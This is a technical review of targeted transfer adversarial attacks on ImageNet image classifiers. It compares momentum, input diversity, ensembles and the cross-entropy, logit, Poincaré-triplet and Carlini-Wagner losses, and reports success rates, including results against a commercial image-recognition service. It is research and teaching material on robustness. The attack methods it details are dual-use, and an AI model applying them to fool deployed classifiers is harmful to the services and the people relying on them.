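# Targeted transfer attacks on image classifiers: logit, margin and feature-based objectives and their iteration costs

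## What a targeted transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "viaduct" and "sea lion". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it incorrectly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's answer is any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the answer is the target class, a wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand.

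Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest Google Brain ran at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, and can therefore compute how each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker with probing lacks the weights but can send pictures to the network and see its outputs. A black-box attacker without probing has no access to the weights and cannot query the network.

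Transfer attacks belong to the last level. The attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate model, a network whose weights the attacker has, and then gives the altered picture to the victim model, a different network that the attacker has never queried. This can work because different models learn similar decision boundaries around a given picture, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains. Most of the difficulty comes from the remaining differences between those boundaries.

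### The iterative sign-gradient attack

The raw scores that a classifier gives its classes are its logits, $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To steer a picture toward the target class $y_t$, the attacker needs a single number that falls as the picture gets closer to the goal. This number is the loss, $J$. The customary choice is cross-entropy, $J(x, y_t) = -\log p_{y_t}$, which is about 4.6 when the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 1% and about 0.1 when it gives 90%. (Other losses exist, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal for targeted attacks.)

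A perturbation budget, ε, keeps the alteration small. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and no value may differ from its original by more than ε. With the usual ε of 16, the attacker can change each of the about 268,000 values in a 299 by 299 pixel image by up to 16.

The basic method lowers the loss in small steps. It starts from the clean picture, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_t)\right)\right\}$$

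The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attack uses only the sign of each rate. It moves every colour value by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips any value that falls outside the budget. An untargeted attack replaces the target with the true label and the minus sign with a plus, so it moves values in the direction that raises the loss for the true label.

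In this example, which uses invented gradients, one colour value starts at 120, with ε = 16 and $\alpha$ = 2. The first gradient for this value is +0.006, so raising the value would raise the loss, and the attack lowers it to 118. Every other value in the picture has also moved by 2, so the attack runs the new picture through the surrogate and computes a fresh gradient. This gradient is −0.001, so the value goes back up to 120. The second gradient is six times weaker than the first, but both steps are the same size because only the gradient's sign matters. If the sign had stayed positive, the value would have reached 104 after eight steps, and clipping would have held it there.

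Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. Untargeted attacks usually run for about ten steps, while targeted attacks need hundreds.

### Momentum, smoothing, input diversity and ensembles

In this basic form, the attack fits the surrogate too closely. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the victim to the test data, so an alteration that exploits quirks of the surrogate is overfitted and fails on other models. Three standard additions are meant to prevent this.

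Momentum, the contribution of Dong and colleagues themselves, replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu \cdot g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n, y_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_n, y_t) \rVert_1}$$

The attack then steps against the sign of $g_{n+1}$. The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and the decay factor $\mu$, usually 1, sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. In the example above, if the whole gradient is about equally large at both steps, the strong early push outweighs the weak later one, and the colour value goes on to 116 instead of turning back. In ten-step untargeted attacks computed on the network Inception-v3 and tested on the related Inception-v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%.

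Gradient smoothing, also known as translation invariance, averages each gradient value with its neighbours by convolving the gradient with a small matrix of weights $W$, so that the attack steps against $\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_n, y_t))$. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method's inventors wanted an alteration that would still work if the whole picture shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy takes a lot of computation, and smoothing the single gradient of the unshifted picture approximates the result with almost no extra work.

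Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the picture before the surrogate processes it. The attack uses the gradient $\nabla_x J(T(x_n; p), y_t)$, where $T$ applies this change with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the picture alone. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, set $p$ to 0.5, drew a new side length between 299 and 329 pixels each time, and padded the resized picture to 330 by 330 with zeros placed at random around it. They took the idea from data augmentation, which trains networks on cropped and resized copies so that they do not memorise particular pictures. A higher $p$ tends to raise success on unseen models and lower it somewhat on the surrogate.

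In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested input diversity, momentum and smoothing separately in targeted attacks. Input diversity produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum and smoothing each hardly improved on the basic attack. Combining all three worked best. They tentatively suggest that momentum stabilizes the update direction without aiming it better at the target class, and that smoothing applies the same kernel at every step, whereas input diversity draws a new transformation each time.

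The effect of input diversity depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared attacks with and without it, using both ordinary surrogates and adversarially trained ones, which have learned from adversarial examples to resist them. Input diversity raised the average success rate on four victims from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained surrogate. These attacks were untargeted, so the figures may not carry over to targeted ones, but they are a reason not to assume that input diversity always helps.

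The remaining device is to attack several surrogates at once. If one alteration fools all of them, it is less likely to rest on the peculiarities of any. In an equal-weight ensemble of $K$ surrogates the attacker averages their logits,

$$z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z^{(k)}(x)$$

and computes the loss from the average. One can also average the probabilities or the losses. Dong and colleagues compared the three on untargeted attacks and found logits consistently best on the held-out model: with Inception-v3 held out, momentum attacks reached 87.9% with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Each step now needs a gradient through every member, so computation grows with the size of the ensemble.

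### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim's predicted label for the altered image, $f_v(x')$, differs from the true label $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f_v(x')$ equals the attacker's chosen label, $y_t$. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels satisfy the first condition and one satisfies the second. An untargeted attack has to push the image out of the region the victim labels correctly, into any other region. A targeted attack has to push it into the region the victim labels $y_t$, and the attacker cannot inspect that region's location or shape.

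Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, examined these regions directly. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the labels that five networks gave to points on a plane through it. One direction of the plane followed the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and the other was random. The boundaries of the region with the correct label lined up well across the networks, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer. But no network gave more than 21 different labels on the plane, so for each network the plane contained no targeted examples for at least 979 classes. Far from the original photograph, the networks' labels also differed from one another. The count of 21 comes from one plane through one image and can't be generalized, but it is consistent with their finding that attacks that take one large step along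 the gradient mostly miss the target class even on the surrogate.

"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" was the first paper to measure targeted transfer on ImageNet networks. It used 100 photographs that all five of its networks classified correctly, each with a hand-picked target class far in meaning from the true one. The attack minimised the cross-entropy loss with Adam, a standard optimiser, for 100 steps, by which point the loss had stopped falling. Every photograph reached its target class on the surrogate, but only 0% to 4% did on the other four networks. Allowing larger alterations did not help, and the best rate was still only 10% when a target among the victim's five most likely labels counted as a hit. Untargeted attacks on the same photographs, using the same kind of optimisation, fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

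Attacking an ensemble did help. Liu and colleagues held out one network at a time and attacked the other four together, averaging their probabilities with equal weights.

| Victim | Targeted success from single surrogates | Targeted success from an ensemble of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

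Two facts make the results in the right-hand column less impressive. The three ResNets are versions of one design, so when one was the victim, the other two were in the ensemble. Attacks succeeded much less often against VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no other version of their design in the ensemble. The alterations were also large by present standards. Their root mean square deviation, a kind of average change per colour value, was about 23 for single surrogates and about 30 for ensembles. Under a budget of ε = 16, it could never exceed 16, even if the attacker changed every value by the maximum allowed.

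Results over the following year were no more encouraging. Dong and colleagues attacked ensembles of six networks using momentum, 20 steps and an ε of 48, three times the usual budget. The ensemble assigned the images to the target class more than 99% of the time, compared with 11% to 18% for a held-out ordinary network and less than 1% for a held-out adversarially trained one. In the NIPS contest, where Kurakin and colleagues ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1 and the best targeted entry 0.40. Both came from the same team, which reported that its targeted examples had not transferred at all in its own trials, so it had aimed at several widely used public networks. Much of its 0.40 score presumably came from defences built on those networks, in which case it is weak evidence of transfer to unknown ones.

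Targeted transfer seemed nearly impossible until Zhao and colleagues ran the simple attacks for far longer and with a different loss. Even then, getting a model to output the target label remained much harder than getting it to miss the true one. They computed their strongest attack on an ensemble of four dissimilar networks and tested it on Google's commercial image-recognition service with 100 images. The attack removed the true label from the service's answers for 51% of the images and put the target label among the answers for 18%.

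### The usual test and its success rate

Most later work uses images from that contest. Kurakin and colleagues collected new images that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that nobody could have tuned a method to them. They labelled the images with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images they released to contestants for development are now known as the ImageNet-compatible dataset. Each has a true label and an assigned target label, both from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so any ImageNet classifier can serve as surrogate or victim.

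The contest drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch and allowed five seconds of computing per picture. Researchers have since settled on ε = 16 and dropped the time limit. Zhao and colleagues use 300 steps with a step size of 2. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, also uses 300 steps, but with a step size of 1.6 and pictures shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.

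The targeted success rate over $N$ pictures is the share that the victim assigns to the target class:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, f_v(x'_i) = y_{t,i} \,\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not. Putting the surrogate in place of $f_v$ gives the white-box success rate, which is a poor guide to the first. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, an objective called Po+Trip, which shrinks a special distance between the logits and the target label, reached the target on 100% of pictures on its surrogate, ResNet-50, and on 5.0% when VGG-16 was the victim. An attack that simply raises the target's logit managed only 57.2% on the surrogate but 22.8% on VGG-16. The benchmark's overall averages for the two, 11.6% and 14.8%, look fairly close, but they include the surrogate's own column. Without it they come to about 4.3% and 11.2%.

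Success rates also depend on which pictures are counted, so rates from different papers are comparable only if their denominators match. Gu and colleagues define a fooling rate that divides successes on the victim by the number of pictures that fooled the surrogate, not by all pictures. By that definition, the 22.8% above could become as much as 40% without any change to the pictures. Others count only pictures that the victim originally classified correctly. Jiang and Chen measured the harm from input diversity as 10.3 percentage points over all pictures and 12.1 over the correctly classified ones.

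A success rate also doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. An attack that lifts the target class from 800th to second in the victim's ranking scores the same as one that does nothing, so Gu and colleagues suggest reporting the target's rank as well. The target's starting rank also affects how hard the task is. The task is almost untargeted if the classifier already ranks the target second, and hardest if the target is the least likely class.

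Finally, the attack computes with fractional pixel values, and some studies test the image in that form, even though ordinary image files store whole numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before giving it to the victim model, since a real attacker would have to send a file.

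## Cross-entropy and the target-logit loss

The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, shrinks as an attack succeeds. Two groups of researchers blamed this for the poor transfer of targeted attacks, and each proposed a different loss. One of these losses simply raises the target class's logit, and it increased the success rate from 42.6% to 72.5% in a standard test. Others have reproduced that result. The shrinking-gradient explanation is less well supported, because the attack discards the size of the gradient before it changes any pixel.

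### The gradient of cross-entropy

Writing the softmax formula into $-\log p_t$ turns cross-entropy into a function of the logits:

$$L_{CE} = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here $z_t$ and $p_t$ are the target class's logit and probability. The derivative for the target's logit differs from the derivative for the logit $z_i$ of any other class:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i$$

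Since the attack moves against the gradient, it pushes the target's logit up with weight $1 - p_t$ and each competitor's logit down with weight $p_i$. The competitors' weights also add up to $1 - p_t$, so all the weights approach zero as $p_t$ approaches 1.

Suppose a surrogate with three classes gives logits of 10 for the target and 4 and 2 for the other two. The exponentials are about 22,026, 55 and 7, so $p_t$ is about 0.997. The gradient is then about −0.003 on the target's logit and +0.0025 and +0.0003 on the others. Earlier in the attack, with the target's logit at 2 and the others at 10 and 4, the gradient on the target's logit would have been −0.9997, about 350 times larger in magnitude.

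The logits come from the network's last layer. It takes a feature vector $\phi$, multiplies it by a separate list of weights $W_i$ for each class, and adds a constant: $z_i = W_i^T\phi + b_i$. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, carry the gradient back one stage further, to $\phi$:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = \sum_i p_i\,(W_i - W_t)$$

It helps to split this expression into a size and a direction. With $q_i = p_i/(1 - p_t)$, the share of the remaining probability that competitor $i$ holds, it becomes

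$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = -(1 - p_t)\Big(W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i\Big)$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks the gradient. The bracketed term sets its direction, toward the target's weights and away from a weighted average of the competitors' weights. In the example, this term is $W_t - 0.88\,W_2 - 0.12\,W_3$, so the stronger competitor has most of the weight in that average. The backward pass from $\phi$ to the pixels is linear, so $1 - p_t$ scales every pixel's gradient equally.

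This algebra does not determine how large the gradient at the pixels is in practice, because the network's own slopes also change as the image changes. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) measured that gradient over 20 steps, averaging over ten images, and found that it falls when the attack uses cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues followed 100 images attacked on ResNet-50 and found that the cross-entropy loss quickly approached zero.

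### The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss

Li and colleagues saw two faults in cross-entropy, and their loss has one term for each. First, if the new gradients keep shrinking, the old ones dominate the momentum sum, so successive updates become nearly identical and the attack can no longer change direction near the goal. They call this "noise curing". Second, the attack aims only at the target class, so the altered image may remain close to its true class. The gradient above does push the true class down, but only with a weight equal to its probability, which soon becomes tiny.

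The Poincaré term replaces cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. All points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and distances grow without limit near its surface:

$$L_{Po} = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The point $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, which places it inside the ball. The point $v$ represents the target class and is a list with 0.9999 for the target and 0 for every other class. Li and colleagues use 0.9999 instead of 1 because a point with 1 would lie exactly on the surface, infinitely far from every other point. As $u$ approaches the surface near $v$, a movement of the same size changes the distance more, so the gradient should grow as the attack nears the target, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks.

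With a target logit of 10 and other logits of 4 and 2, $u$ is (0.625, 0.25, 0.125) and the Poincaré distance is about 9.0. Raising the target logit to 20 lowers the distance to about 8.4. Doubling all three logits leaves it at 9.0, because $u$ depends only on their proportions. Raising the target logit therefore doesn't reduce the Poincaré term if the other logits rise in the same proportion.

It is less clear how much the geometry contributes with 1,000 classes. If the target's logit is 20 and the other 999 have an average absolute value of 1, the absolute values sum to 1,019 and $u$ has a length of only about 0.04. That is close to the centre of the ball, far from the region where distances grow steeply. These logits are invented, but a similarly small $u$ may help explain why Li and colleagues measured only mild growth in the gradient.

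The triplet term deals with the true class. It measures how far the logit vector $z$ points away from a class, then compares the target class $y_t$ with the true class $y$:

$$L_{Trip} = \big[D(z, y_t) - D(z, y) + \gamma\big]_+, \qquad D(z, c) = 1 - \frac{|z_c|}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

The bracket with the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and the margin $\gamma$ is 0.007. If both logits are positive, the triplet term drops to zero once the target's logit exceeds the true class's by 0.007 times the length of $z$. In the three-class example, that length is about 11, so a difference of 0.08 is enough. The term therefore acts mainly while the target's logit is below or about equal to the true class's on the surrogate. The complete loss is $L_{Po} + 0.01\,L_{Trip}$.

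Li and colleagues tested the Poincaré and triplet terms with 20 steps on ensembles of five networks, holding out a sixth as the victim. Averaged over the six possible victims, the targeted success rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy and input diversity, 35.9% with the Poincaré term in place of cross-entropy, and 38.0% when the triplet term was added. But the Poincaré term alone left more images classified under their true label than cross-entropy did. Adding the triplet term reduced that number, as intended.

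### The target-logit loss and its results

Zhao and colleagues chose a much simpler remedy. They drop the softmax and use the target's logit with its sign reversed:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial \phi} = -W_t$$

The gradient of the target-logit loss is −1 with respect to the target's logit at every step, however confident the surrogate has become, and zero with respect to every other logit. Zhao and colleagues claimed that nobody had noticed how well logit attacks transfer, but they did not claim that attacking logits was a new idea.

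The logit loss has no lower limit, which can matter when adding a second term. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that adding a feature-similarity term to the logit loss brought only a modest gain, and attributes this to the logit loss being unbounded while the similarity is bounded. However, the gradients of the two terms are a better guide to their balance than their values. The logit loss has a constant slope in $z_t$, while a bounded similarity must flatten as it nears its maximum, so the balance can still shift toward the logit.

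Zhao and colleagues compared the three losses on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with the usual ε of 16 and 300 steps. Every attack also used momentum, smoothing and input diversity.

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré-plus-triplet | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.4% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
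| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 10.9% | 7.7% | 38.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 3.5% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13.2% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

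The target-logit loss has the highest success rate in all twelve rows. Its lead is largest in absolute terms with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. With VGG-16, cross-entropy almost never succeeds, while the logit loss reaches 11% to 13% on two of the three victims. The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss is much less consistent. It clearly beats cross-entropy from ResNet-50, loses to it from DenseNet-121, and is within one percentage point of it from the other two surrogates, so a test on ResNet-50 alone would make it look like a dependable improvement.

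The figures for ResNet-50 are stable across papers. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-50 as the source model, averaging five runs. Cross-entropy reached 42.7% on DenseNet-121 and 29.1% on VGG-16, Poincaré-plus-triplet reached 54.8% and 34.7%, and the target logit reached 71.8% and 62.4%. They built on Zhao and colleagues' released code, so any error in it would have carried over. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports similar rates for cross-entropy from ResNet-50, with 44.9% on DenseNet-121 and 30.5% on VGG-16.

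Targeted attacks rarely transfer to or from Inception-v3 with any of the losses. They succeeded on at most 9.4% of images when it was the victim and 5.3% when it was the surrogate. Differences between losses are hard to trust at such low rates, because a single image accounts for 0.1 percentage points. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, for example, the logit loss beat cross-entropy by five images. In the five-run averages of Weng and colleagues, the logit loss reached only 3.0% from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, rather than 5.3%, and cross-entropy reached 1.9%.

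Zhao and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the low transfer rates on Inception-v3, but they tested neither and list the question as open. The first is its unusually elaborate design, with parallel convolutions of several sizes and two auxiliary classifiers, which might make it hard to attack. The second is that it lacks skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow and which earlier work had linked to better transfer. VGG-16 also lacks them, while ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have them.

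### Does the vanishing gradient explain the gap?

Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to how the gradient behaves. With cross-entropy, the gradient tends to vanish as $p_t$ approaches 1, which happens early in the attack, so further steps achieve little. The logit loss has a constant gradient of −1 with respect to the target logit, so the attack can keep improving.

However, the attack uses only the gradient's signs. Multiplying every pixel's gradient by 0.003 changes no signs, so the factor $1 - p_t$ has no effect on the step on its own. Momentum could make the gradient's size matter, but the formula Zhao and colleagues give for it divides gradients to put them all on the same scale, so $1 - p_t$ cancels at every step of the attack as they describe it.

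An experiment by Weng and colleagues supports this reasoning. They divided all logits by 100 before the softmax, which made the gradient at the features about a hundred times smaller than with the logit loss. The attack's success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was still 72.3%, against 71.8% for the logit loss, so a gradient that is small throughout the attack evidently does not reduce transfer.

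A gradient that starts large and then shrinks could still hinder the attack if the momentum formula omitted the division by the gradient's norm. This is a realistic possibility, because the algorithm that Li and colleagues print for their own attack adds raw gradients to the running sum. Suppose that the first five gradients push one colour value upward with a size of 1 each, and all later ones push it downward with a size of 0.003. With raw sums and no decay, the later gradients would need about 1,700 steps to reverse the direction. With the division, five steps would cancel the early push. So whether the vanishing gradient hinders the attack can depend on a single line of code. Running cross-entropy with and without the division would test this, but neither paper's main experiments include that comparison.

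Li and colleagues have evidence for noise curing in the version that divides the gradients. The cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way, was very high in the last few of the 20 steps with cross-entropy and lower with the Poincaré distance. But part of this pattern would arise with any loss, because without momentum decay each new gradient is a smaller fraction of the running sum. Even if all the gradients had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, the similarity between successive sums would rise from 0.71 at the second step to about 0.97 at the twentieth. And if the Poincaré attack used raw gradients, as its printed algorithm does, while cross-entropy used divided ones, the comparison changed the momentum rule as well as the loss.

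An experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran for another purpose avoids the momentum question. They started from random noise, removed the perturbation budget, and optimised 4,000 images toward random target classes, leaving out momentum because it hurts in this setting. If the attack otherwise took the same sign steps, the size of the gradient could not have influenced it. Cross-entropy still had the lowest success rate, with 69.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 84.1% for the target logit and 88.1% for Poincaré-plus-triplet. On VGG-16 the rates were 54.1%, 74.2% and 67.8%. The results are weak evidence of how large the gap should be under a budget of 16, because these images have no original photograph to overcome, but they are good evidence that something other than gradient shrinkage holds cross-entropy back.

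The same reasoning weakens Zhao and colleagues' objection to Poincaré-plus-triplet. They argue that its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the minimum, especially on ensembles of dissimilar networks, where the loss surface is less smooth. The loss did perform worse than cross-entropy on such ensembles, but these attacks fix the step at 2 units. Zhao and colleagues also varied the step size and found that it hardly mattered for any of the three losses, with larger steps slightly better if anything. Something close to overshooting could occur if momentum summed raw gradients, because the latest, larger gradients would outweigh the earlier ones. But under the formula they print, the successes and failures of Poincaré-plus-triplet must both come from the directions it produces.

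### Numerical precision and ensembles

Before turning to direction, there are two ways in which a small gradient can matter even to an attack that uses only signs.

One reason the cross-entropy gradient can vanish is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough number becomes exactly zero, which has no sign. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that this happens once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

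Such gaps occur in Neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence where most gaps exceed the 32-bit limit, many by thousands. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) reports that a white-box attack with cross-entropy reduced this model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.1%. When the logits were rescaled before the softmax, the attack reduced it to 40.1%. For TRADES, a defence whose gaps stay below 10, the same change lowered accuracy under attack only from 55.2% to 53.3%.

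Targeted transfer attacks look more like the TRADES case. Weng and colleagues found that under cross-entropy on ResNet-50, the target logit's lead over competing logits levels off at roughly 10, which is below the 16-bit limit and far below the 32-bit limit.

Rounding errors can appear before the gradient reaches zero. Yu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the relative error. When the target already ranks first, as it does once a targeted attack has succeeded on the surrogate, this bound is inversely proportional to $1 - p_t$. For the three-class example, if the gap between the top two logits has a gradient of size 1, the bound is about 0.004% in 32-bit arithmetic and about 35% in 16-bit. Rounding errors might therefore weaken an attack run in 16-bit arithmetic but should have little effect on one run in 32-bit.

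Yu and Xu nevertheless regard rounding as a basic reason why cross-entropy attacks fail. They rescaled the logits to hold the top gap at different values, and the attack was strongest where the measured rounding error was smallest, at a gap of about 1. But rescaling also changes the weights $q_i$ that the gradient gives to the competitors, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The results followed a similar pattern in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, apart from the gap at which the attack collapsed. If rounding were the main cause, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed most of the pattern. Their attacks were also white-box, so they don't measure transfer, and were mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

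Gradient size can also matter when the attack averages the losses of several surrogates, because each surrogate's gradient is scaled by its own factor $1 - p_t$. If one surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.997 and another gives it 0.60, the factors are 0.003 and 0.40, so the second surrogate has more than a hundred times the weight of the first. Taking the sign afterwards does not restore the balance, because the attack has already added the gradients. This weighting may be reasonable, since it favors the surrogate that is less confident in the target. But surrogates that are already confident in the target have almost no influence on the image, even though they could still contribute to a direction that works on all of them.

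The imbalance disappears if the attack averages the logits instead, as Li and colleagues do. There is then one softmax and one $p_t$, so the shrinking factor is the same for all members and cancels. For the target-logit loss, the two kinds of averaging are identical because both give the average of $-z_t$ over the surrogates. This follows from the formulas and may affect comparisons on ensembles, but it doesn't affect the table above, where every attack used a single surrogate.

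### Direction and the competing logits

The target-logit loss also replaces the bracket in the cross-entropy gradient, $W_t - \sum q_i W_i$, with $W_t$ alone. The softmax concentrates the weights $q_i$ on the competitors that currently rank highest on the surrogate. In the three-class example, a competitor that leads the other by two logits gets 88% of the weight. Cross-entropy therefore uses part of each step to lower the logits of a few classes, but quite different classes may rank near the top on the victim.

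Dividing the logits by 100 removes this concentration by spreading $q_i$ almost evenly over the 999 competitors. Weng and colleagues note that the weights of all classes add up to nearly zero, so what remains is approximately $W_t$. This is why the attack with divided logits behaves like the target-logit loss, and why its success rate is much higher than the 42.7% of ordinary cross-entropy. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gradient's direction, because the division also stops $1 - p_t$ from shrinking, which would matter if momentum summed raw gradients. Still, this result and those from attacks without momentum make direction the best-supported explanation of the gap.

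To illustrate the difference, suppose the target class has one strong competitor, both weight vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6 because the two classes look alike. For each loss, the feature vector then moves one unit in the direction that reduces that loss fastest.

| Direction | Target's logit | Competitor's logit | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit: along $W_t$ | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
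| Cross-entropy: along $W_t - W_c$ | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.89 |

Cross-entropy widens the target's lead on the surrogate more than twice as fast as the target-logit loss does, but raises the target's own logit less than half as fast. If only the lead on the surrogate mattered, cross-entropy would have the better direction. A real attack can change the features only through the pixels, so the actual changes will differ.

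Zhao and colleagues suggest that the logit loss might transfer better because targeted transfer depends on features of the target class that different networks learn and people can also recognise. Their attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation produced images with visible traits of the target. They also used each loss to compute a single perturbation per class, starting from a plain grey image, and added it to all 1,000 photographs. When tested on the network used to compute them, the ResNet-50 perturbations succeeded 22.8% of the time with the logit loss and 9.2% with cross-entropy, averaged over all 1,000 classes. On VGG-16, the rates were 65.9% and 20.1%. The perturbations from the logit loss also looked more like the target class. This experiment doesn't test transfer between networks, but it shows that the logit loss produces a pattern that depends less on the particular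 photograph.

The table also shows a weakness of the target-logit loss: the competitor's logit rises along with the target's. A step along $W_t$ changes each competitor's logit in proportion to the dot product $W_i^T W_t$, and the loss has no term to limit the logits of classes that resemble the target. Weng and colleagues observed this on 50 images attacked on ResNet-50. The target's logit and its lead both kept growing over the steps, but the logits of the strongest competitors also rose considerably. A victim model that weights the shared features a little differently could then predict one of those competitors. Pushing competitors' logits down does not always hurt transfer. Cross-entropy with its logits divided by 5 still does this, and it reached 77.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, six points more than the target-logit loss.

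## Objectives that widen the logit margin

Margin losses are meant to widen the gap between the target logit and its competitors, which can rise along with the target under the target-logit loss. The oldest margin loss transfers worse than the target-logit loss, while several newer ones transfer better. The most likely reason is that the oldest loss pushes down only the strongest competitor, whereas the successful ones push down many classes.

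### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this loss in 2017:

$$L_{CW} = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum picks out the strongest competitor, so the loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The confidence parameter κ sets a floor. If $W_c$ is the strongest competitor's weight vector, the gradient at the features is

$$\frac{\partial L_{CW}}{\partial \phi} = \begin{cases} -(W_t - W_c) & \text{if the margin is below } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{if it is above } \kappa \end{cases}$$

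With a target logit of 10 and competitors at 4 and 2, the margin is 6. If κ is 20, the attack keeps pushing the target logit up and the competitor at 4 down, both at full strength. If κ were 0, the gradient would have disappeared as soon as the target took the lead.

The loss was originally part of an attack that looks for the smallest successful alteration. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes this attack as minimising the squared size of the alteration plus a constant times $L_{CW}$, where κ sets how far past the boundary the image must go. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), points out that κ = 0 gives fragile examples, because a slight further change may undo them.

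A higher κ should therefore help transfer, and *TREND* (2020) found that raising κ from 0 to 30 did. But the perturbations also grew, both in total size and in the largest change to any value, so either the wider margin or the larger perturbations could explain the improvement.

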